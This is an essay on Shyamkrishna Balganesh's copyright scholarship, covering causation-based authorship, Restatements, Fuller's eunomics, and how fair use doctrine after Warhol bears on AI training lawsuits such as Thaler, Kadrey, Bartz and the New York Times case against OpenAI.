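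Causation alone also seems unlikely to settle who is an author. A stenographer who takes dictation causes the recording of a speech but not its expression, so a court has to know whether it is tracing the cause of the recording or of the expression. Intention may matter as well. An artist who leaves a steel plate in the rain to rust, planning to exhibit it, has little control over the pattern but means to make a work and decides whether to keep the result. Some scholars would call that authorship, but on Balganesh's approach the rain seems to be another undirected natural force. David Nimmer, his coauthor on the treatise, had argued in 2001 that authorship requires intention. Balganesh replied that courts have recognized authors without any proof of intention and have rejected authorship claims from people who clearly had it.

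The article, published years before image generators were in wide use, briefly discusses works made by computers. Under British law, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Balganesh described this as a presumption about causation. He thought such presumptions could reduce litigation over new technologies, but that Congress seemed content to leave the question to the courts. In Columbia Law School's 2021 profile of him, he compared art made by an AI-programmed robot with the monkey selfie and early photography. He said all three raise the question "What amount of human involvement do we want" before we call someone an author.

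A person who types a prompt into an image generator would pass the test of creation in fact for the same reason that Slater does. The dispute would then be about how much control the person had. With a five-word prompt, the system determines nearly everything about the composition, while someone who revises an image over many rounds and edits it by hand determines much more of it. The test's result for AI output therefore varies from case to case. The test does rule out the AI system itself as the author, which is how the applicant in the Thaler case named it. Balganesh's CV lists an unpublished work called "Artificial Causation".

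In *Liability, Authorship, & Symmetrial Causation in AI-Generated Outputs* (2023), Alhadeff applied the test to a more extreme case, in which one prompt leads an AI system to use other AI systems to produce many outputs. Under Balganesh's framework, he wrote, "no human could reasonably be found as the factual or legal cause". He is probably right about legal creation, because the user has almost no control over any one output, but he is wrong about creation in fact, because none of the outputs would exist without the prompt.

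Alhadeff's broader objection is that scholars analyze authorship and infringement separately. A painter who paints a mouse may gain a copyright or may be liable for infringing Disney's. With AI, a person could face that liability without being able to gain a copyright. In February 2023 the Copyright Office decided that the author of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* had no copyright in its individual images, because the image generator Midjourney had originated them. Yet a user who asks for "a cartoon mouse" and unknowingly receives Mickey Mouse might still be liable for the copy. Alhadeff thought that if either the user or the AI company is the author, the other should not be liable for infringement.

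Balganesh's own account of causation suggests a reply to Alhadeff. Balganesh adopted the view, common among tort scholars, that what counts as a cause depends on why one is asking. Courts ask about authorship to reward creation and about infringement to protect an earlier author, so the same act could count as a cause for one purpose but not the other. Alhadeff conceded that the law need not treat the two alike, and his argument is strongest as a point about fairness to the user who asked for a mouse.

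### Which institution should decide

Balganesh wanted judges to develop the causation requirement, which assumes that judges should make copyright law. In "Copyright as Legal Process" (2020), he traced how American lawyers' views on that role changed. They once saw copyright as a private right that an author held against a copier. During the twentieth century, they came to see it as a public system and to care more about which institution should decide a question than about what the author and the copier owed each other.

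He attributed much of the change to the Legal Process school, which Henry Hart and Albert Sacks led at Harvard in the 1950s. They taught that a legal system should give each kind of decision to the body best equipped to make it, and that everyone else should respect the outcome. The Copyright Act of 1976 fits this approach, since Congress left fair use largely to the courts, wrote its own detailed rules for cable television, and set up a tribunal to adjust certain royalty rates.

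This history complicates Balganesh's 2012 articles, which described copyright as a duty that one person owes another. By his own later account, most American lawyers had stopped thinking of it that way decades earlier. The two claims can both be true, because a copyright lawsuit still has the form of a private dispute even if the lawyers in it defend the rules by pointing to public goals. The 2012 articles are then better read as an argument for recovering an older view than as a description of how lawyers think now.

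The Supreme Court considered the role of judges in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, decided in April 2020. Balganesh had filed an amicus brief for the nonprofit. A private company had written the annotations to Georgia's code for a state commission. The Court held, five to four, that legislators cannot be considered authors of what they produce in their official work, and that the commission was in effect part of the legislature. This rule came from nineteenth-century decisions about court opinions, and Congress had never explicitly applied it to state law.

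In "Long Live the Common Law of Copyright!" (2021), Balganesh read the decision as giving judges an active role in developing copyright, by reasoning from principle as well as by reading the statute. The decision helps his case for a causation requirement, because the Court developed the meaning of the word "author" without waiting for Congress. But that help is limited, because the justices were extending a rule more than a century old, while Balganesh was asking courts to adopt a new one.

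### Restatements of a statute

The American Law Institute's copyright project raised the same problem in a different way. Restatements began in the 1920s to bring order to the common law, where a rule might be scattered across hundreds of decisions with no official wording, but copyright law is already written in a statute. In "Restatements of Statutory Law" (2021), Balganesh and Peter Menell criticized the institute for using the traditional format anyway. If a Restatement rewords a section of the Act, judges have two versions of the same rule. The new version is unnecessary if it means the same thing, and it competes with the law Congress passed if it doesn't.

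This objection is strong where the Act is detailed, but weak on topics the Act barely covers, such as substantial similarity. Judges created that test, so a Restatement can summarize it much as it would a rule of tort law. Balganesh has long insisted that much of copyright law is judge-made, and he was an adviser to the project, so his complaint is best understood as one about method. He returned to it in 2023 when he commented on the draft about fair use.

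In "Relying on Restatements" (2022), he moved beyond copyright to ask how much weight judges should give Restatements in general. The institute cannot make law, but courts regularly cite its rules as authority. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2015 that modern Restatements were of questionable value because their drafters had begun to propose what the law should be. A judge who relies on one therefore needs to know whether a passage reports existing decisions or recommends a change.

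### Legal internalism

Balganesh and Taisu Zhang's "Legal Internalism in Modern Histories of Copyright" (2021) reviews recent books on how copyright developed. Balganesh and Zhang thought that historians left out the lawyers when they explained changes in copyright through new technology, business interests or ideas about art, as they often do. People who work in copyright treat it as a coherent system with its own boundaries, and Balganesh told Columbia Law School that they "are only allowed to use a finite number of arguments". That restriction affects how the law develops. He presented the idea as a response to the belief that only outside forces matter, and did not deny that they matter too.

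The growth of portrait studios explains why photographers wanted protection in the 1880s, but the central question in the dispute over Sarony's portrait of Wilde, whether a photograph could have an "author", came from the Constitution. It allows Congress to protect the writings of authors, so Sarony's lawyers had to argue in those terms.

A skeptic would answer that lawyers can usually find an acceptable argument for whatever result they want. The best evidence against this would be cases in which powerful interests lost because no acceptable legal argument supported the result they wanted. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether legal reasoning changed the outcome or only the wording of the opinion.

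Balganesh continued to work on the subject after joining Columbia, though when he arrived he said of his plans for further papers that "it may all peter out". In October 2024 he presented "Legal Internalism as a Mode of Reasoning" at a conference in Düsseldorf on private law and legal realism.

### Lon Fuller and eunomics

His recent theoretical work draws on Lon Fuller, a Harvard professor who died in 1978. Fuller is known for his writing on contracts and for his claim that a legal system must meet certain standards to be law, such as making its rules public and clear. Readers have usually treated these as separate subjects. In *Interactional Ordering*, Balganesh (2025) argues that Fuller connected them in less familiar writings, which together contain the outline of a theory of private law.

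On this theory, obligations begin in dealings between individuals who are trying to live freely among others. Two merchants who trade for years, for example, come to rely on each other's habits of delivery and payment. If they fall out, a court that enforces those expectations recognizes obligations that already existed. Balganesh calls this "interactional ordering" and treats the common law as a means of enforcing it. He contrasts this view with legal positivism, which holds that law depends on social facts such as enactment rather than its merits, and with legal realism, which emphasizes the policies and circumstances behind judges' decisions.

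The theory suits contracts better than copyright. A stranger who copies a novel has usually had no dealings with the novelist, and the duty not to copy comes from an act of Congress. Extending the theory to copyright would require showing that readers and writers already share expectations about copying and that the statute enforces them. It is plausible that they share expectations about passing off someone else's novel as one's own, but much less so about the length of the copyright term.

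"Eunomics" is Fuller's word for the study of good order and workable social arrangements. He thought that contracts, courts, legislation and other ways of organizing people each suit some tasks and not others, and that scholars should study which tasks each one suits. Balganesh used the word in the title of "The Eunomics of Intellectual Property", which he presented at UCLA and Columbia in 2024 and at Berkeley and Harvard in early 2025. His September 2025 CV listed the paper as forthcoming in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2026.

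Fuller considered courts badly suited to problems in which every decision affects many others, such as setting wages and prices across an economy. In copyright, setting royalty rates for thousands of songs is such a problem, but courts are well suited to deciding whether one songwriter copied another.

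## Fair use and generative AI: public comments from 2021 to 2026

Journalists first consulted Balganesh about ordinary copyright news. According to Columbia Law School's list of his press appearances, he spoke to Bloomberg Law in November 2021 about a Supreme Court case involving the clothing chain H&M and mistakes in a copyright registration. In May 2023 he discussed a ruling about Andy Warhol with the same outlet, which was interested in its effect on AI developers as well as artists. Most of the later entries on the list concern AI.

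His comments on AI touch on two legal questions. The first is whether anyone owns what an AI system produces, which depends on the law of authorship. The second is whether a developer may copy books and pictures for training, which depends mainly on fair use.

### Who is the author of AI output?

In 2021, Balganesh compared AI art with early photography to show that the problem it poses for copyright is an old one. He told Columbia Law School that copyright keeps "the same genetic code" as technology changes. He placed the dispute over photography in the early twentieth century, but the Supreme Court decided the case over Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde in 1884. The comparison gives AI artists only limited support, because Sarony chose Wilde's pose, costume and lighting before taking the photograph.

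The best-known American case on AI output, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, did not decide how much human involvement copyright requires. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused. In August 2023 a federal judge in Washington upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" (Pontone, 2023). Balganesh commented on the ruling for Pontone's article in the art magazine Hyperallergic, *AI-Generated Artwork Not Eligible for Copyright, Judge Rules*.

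The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett relied on the text of the Copyright Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The Act ties the length of protection to a human lifespan, lets heirs inherit a copyright, and requires a signature to transfer one. Thaler pointed out that companies count as authors when their employees create works. Millett answered that Congress said only that an employer is "considered the author".

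Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The courts did not consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). Balganesh's two-step causation test would have been most useful here. Thaler would probably pass the first step, because the picture would not exist without him, but he would probably fail the second, because by his own account the machine worked autonomously. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

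The Copyright Office registers works that combine human and AI contributions if the applicant disclaims the AI's part, but it maintains that prompts alone do not make someone an author. Edward Lee of Santa Clara University told Bloomberg Law that a Colorado lawsuit would test this position because the artist had used 624 prompts. Lee also disputed the Office's objection that the same prompt can give different results, arguing that a photographer who captures a bird swooping on its prey without having seen it still gets a copyright. Shubha Ghosh of Syracuse University replied that an AI system supplies far more of the creativity than a camera does. Balganesh's 2017 article partly supports both views, because he accepted that protected works often involve luck but wanted courts to weigh luck against control.

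Balganesh's CV of September 2025 listed "Artificial Causation" as work in progress. In *Overcoming the AI Authorship Taboo*, Balganesh (2026) objects to the formal and informal rules that people in creative fields have adopted to detect and prohibit the use of AI. The law faculty of the National University of Singapore lists the paper among those it has accepted (NUS Law, 2026).

According to the abstract, these rules rest on a misunderstanding of authorship, which requires different amounts of human agency for different types of creativity. Balganesh argues that using AI "to both mediate and generate expression" is compatible with human authorship. The word "generate" extends the argument beyond writers who use AI to tidy up their own sentences. He also says that accepting this use of AI would not displace the human element, so the position is consistent with *Thaler*.

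"Compatible" is a broad term, though. Under his 2017 requirement of control, for example, some people who use AI to generate text could be authors even if most are not. The argument also addresses only one of the reasons for banning AI. A magazine with no theory of authorship may refuse AI stories because it fears receiving thousands of them every week.

### Four factors and one troublesome word

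Training raises its own question, because the copying takes place before there is any output to own. The Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors when they decide whether a use is fair:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was
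4. the effect on the work's potential market or value

Courts consider whether a use is transformative under the first fair use factor. A use is transformative if it adds something new, "with a further purpose or different character". Pierre Leval, a federal judge, proposed the term in a 1990 article, and the Supreme Court adopted it in 1994 in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a rap parody of a love song. A parody is usually transformative because it uses the original to make fun of it.

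Leval's term "transformative" caused trouble because the Copyright Act already used "transformed" to define derivative works, which the copyright owner controls. These include translations, film versions and any other form in which the original is "recast, transformed, or adapted." A film version of a novel transforms it in that sense, so if transformation alone made a use fair, the studio would not have to pay the novelist.

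Balganesh and Menell (2024), in *Going “Beyond” Mere Transformation*, blamed this on the judges who came after *Campbell*, as they had a year earlier in "Misreading Campbell". They pointed out that the 1994 Court never held that the parody was fair. It sent the case back, partly for evidence about the market for derivative works. Lower courts treated its phrase "new expression, meaning, or message" as the whole test.

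The worst example they give is *Cariou v. Prince* (2013). The artist Richard Prince used Patrick Cariou's photographs of Rastafarians in Jamaica in a series of large paintings, adding color, guitars and painted "lozenges". A gallery canceled a planned exhibition of Cariou's pictures because it thought they were part of Prince's show. The federal appeals court in New York found twenty-five of the paintings transformative because their aesthetic differed from that of the photographs.

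*Cariou* was an extreme result, but courts had tended to favor transformative uses for some time. The Copyright Alliance (2025), an advocacy group for copyright owners, cited a study by Neil Netanel, whose book Balganesh had reviewed in 2009. Netanel found that in the cases decided from 2006 through 2010, defendants won every time the court considered their use transformative.

Other courts resisted. In 2020 a federal appeals court in California ruled against a book that combined Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek*. Balganesh, Menell and David Nimmer had filed a brief on the side of Dr. Seuss's company, and the court borrowed its warning that anyone might otherwise publish *Oh the Places Yoda'll Go!*

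### Warhol v. Goldsmith

The Supreme Court returned to the problem in May 2023. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid to use the photograph as a reference for one illustration, which it commissioned from Andy Warhol. Warhol made sixteen works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed another of them to Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith received neither money nor credit. The Court ruled for her, seven to two, on the first fair use factor.

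The majority wrote that a transformative use must "go beyond" the transformation that makes something a derivative work. Menell, Balganesh and Jane Ginsburg had used almost the same words in a brief supporting Goldsmith. Balganesh and Menell admitted to "an element of immodesty" in saying that the Court had adopted their test, but the wording of the opinion and the brief supports their claim.

They divided the Court's reasoning into three parts. The first is that the copier needs an independent justification for using the particular work. A magazine may have a good reason to copy a photograph of an athlete for a story about the game the athlete just played, but it has little reason to do so for a general story about the sport. Similarly, a parody of a song has to borrow from that song, while a satire of society can usually do without any particular one.

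The copier's purpose must also differ from the owner's, and a court judges this by what the copier does with the work, regardless of what the copier says about it. The Warhol Foundation had supplied a magazine with a portrait of the musician Prince, and Goldsmith made her living supplying such portraits to magazines. Finally, the court weighs the justification and the difference in purpose against how commercial the use is. In Balganesh and Menell's view, Richard Prince's paintings of the Rastafarians would have failed this test because he never explained why he needed Cariou's photographs and sold several works for $2 million or more.

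Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accused the majority of describing the purpose so narrowly that it disregarded what artists do. Balganesh and Menell answered that an objective and fairly general description keeps judges from acting as art critics. That is a good reason to ignore the artist's stated intentions, but it does not settle how general the description should be. Balganesh's 2009 foreseeability test had the same problem over Stravinsky and the videocassette.

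In an AI case, the first fair use factor could depend on how the court describes the purpose of the copying. If the court decides that a novel was copied to teach a computer the patterns of language, that purpose differs from the novelist's, but if it decides that the novel was copied to produce fiction for people to read, the two purposes are much the same.

The justification requirement seems harder for developers to meet, because they want many books but seldom need any particular one. But the same is true of a search engine for books, whose value comes from including them all. Balganesh and Menell developed their test for paintings and parodies, and it may not suit a technology built on whole libraries. They also stressed that the Court had decided only the first factor. The legislative history they relied on includes a House report stating that Congress did not want to freeze fair use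 "during a period of rapid technological change".

### The Restatement and the brief against Meta

In September 2023 Balganesh made the argument to the American Law Institute, whose draft Restatement of copyright now covered fair use. In *Comments on Preliminary Draft 9*, Balganesh, Ginsburg and Menell (2023) expressed "deep and persistent concern" about the draft. Two federal judges also criticized it. Leval wanted substantial rewriting, and M. Margaret McKeown wrote that the draft contradicted the Supreme Court on the need for a justification. The three professors had similar objections to the draft's treatment of derivative works.

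The Copyright Alliance used these comments in April 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. A footnote in its brief quotes the professors' statement that many decisions between *Campbell* and *Warhol* reduced fair use to a question of transformation and "are no longer good law". The Alliance argued that this undermined most of the decisions Meta relied on, including *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 ruling that let Google scan millions of books for a search engine.

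The Alliance added that last step itself. The sentence it quoted does not mention AI or name any case, and it applies only to decisions that treated transformation as the whole inquiry. In his Google Books opinion, Leval considered all four fair use factors.

In May 2025 Balganesh, Ginsburg, Menell and Nimmer resigned as advisers to the Restatement. They wrote that one could restate a statute, provided the drafters admitted that they were interpreting it and did so by a consistent method. These drafters, they said, relied on legislative history when it supported their preferences and ignored it when it didn't. The four had asked for a note of their dissent in the text, and the institute had told them that its rules did not allow one. (Balganesh's CV still listed the role that September.)

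Three days later a larger group also resigned, including several people from organizations that represent copyright owners. Their *ALI Resignation Letter* (Arato, Cendali and colleagues, 2025) enclosed the professors' letter and a longer complaint from the head of the Copyright Alliance, who objected that the fair use section gave the Google Books decision as much weight as Supreme Court rulings. The dispute matters to AI developers because Google Books is one of their best precedents.

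### What he has said about training

Balganesh made his fullest public remarks on AI training on May 30, 2023, twelve days after the Warhol decision. He told Bloomberg Law that the ruling "throws important shade" on whether fair use covers machine learning but was "far, far from answering that question" (*Generative AI Debate Braces for Post-Warhol Fair Use Impact*, 2023).

Balganesh was more definite about developers' argument that their use was transformative because it turned input data into new output. He thought this argument was "in some ways off the table", because courts now had to look at the use. He also noted that the Supreme Court had cited the Google Books decision without endorsing it. These points do not imply that training is unlawful. A developer can still argue that its use has a different purpose, which is a better argument than the novelty of the output.

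Balganesh then appeared twice on the legal news site Law.com. On March 1, 2024, he discussed OpenAI's motion to dismiss a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, and on May 23 he discussed Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. Johansson's dispute had little to do with copyright. It concerned the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice.

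His interview with TalksOnLaw appeared that September. The accompanying handout, *AI Models & Copyright Battles*, attributes only one prediction to him by name, that developers may need licenses from copyright owners for training rather than relying solely on fair use. The rest is the publisher's summary and not a reliable guide to his views. It describes the *New York Times* as possibly "moving towards litigation" with OpenAI, although the newspaper had already sued in December 2023.

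In March 2026 he appeared on a Bloomberg Law podcast about *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Supreme Court had ruled that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' infringement merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. The decision might help an AI company whose users ask for infringing pictures, but it does not protect the company against claims over its own copying during training.

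### Will developers need licenses?

The prediction has held up well as a forecast of business practice, though licensing was already under way when he made it. According to the Copyright Alliance, Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for content, and OpenAI reached agreements with News Corp, the Associated Press and the *Financial Times*. But a company may buy a license to avoid a lawsuit, or to get clean and current data, without believing that the law requires one.

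The first court rulings were mixed. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair use defense by Ross Intelligence, which had trained an AI legal research tool on summaries of cases from Westlaw, its competitor. The court relied heavily on *Warhol* in finding that Ross's use was not transformative. Ross's tool was not a generative model, so the decision applies less directly to a chatbot.

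Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and a fair use, but he did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over how it had acquired the books. An AI company that buys and scans its own copies would not owe such a payment.

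In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. But he also wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and that developers would generally have to pay. His opinion supports Balganesh's prediction even though Meta won.

Chhabria's reason was market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-generated books could reduce sales of human-written books even without copying any of them. A group of professors had made a related argument against Meta in the *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (2025). They argued that people also read books to learn how to write, and that human authors have to pay for most of the books they learn from. Balganesh did not sign the brief, but the executive director of the Kernochan Center, which he co-directs, did.

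The case for fair use is stronger than Balganesh's few remarks might suggest. Copyright does not protect facts, style or the patterns of a language, and developers can argue that models mostly take these. Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, told Congress in 2023 that models almost never reproduce protected expression from their training data. Courts have also allowed companies to copy whole programs to study the unprotected parts, though the Delaware court limited those decisions to computer code. Owners also cannot easily rely on lost license fees. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count these fees as harm, because any copier could have paid for permission, so counting them would defeat every claim of fair use.

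Balganesh's earlier work gives developers some further support. Under the foreseeability test he proposed in 2009, copyright would not cover the use of a 1990 novel to train a language model if nobody in 1990 could reasonably have expected such a use. Developers would then need licenses only for more recent books. His 2012 account of copyright as a duty not to copy is also hard to reconcile with market dilution, since publishing a competing novel that takes nothing from an earlier one breaches no duty. Owners would reply that the developer did copy during training, and that the competing novels resulted from that copying.

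The lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York will test these arguments again. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, the *Times* argues that the companies copied its journalism to build commercial substitutes, and that the authors in the California cases failed to show such competition. OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper, and argues that copyright does not protect reported facts. The Justice Department supports OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers.

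In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) counted 56 amicus briefs, 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution. Kang's organization, Authors Alliance, filed one of the briefs for fair use and calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the same point by arguing that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep other people's romance novels off the market.

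Licensing may matter more in New York than it did in California. In 1994, the federal appeals court in New York ruled on a case about Texaco researchers who photocopied journal articles. It held that lost license fees could count as harm where a workable market for licenses existed. That precedent binds Judge Sidney Stein, who will decide whether all or part of the OpenAI case should go to trial. If he applies it to training, the licensing agreements that AI companies have signed since 2023 will become evidence that they should also have paid the other copyright owners whose work they used.
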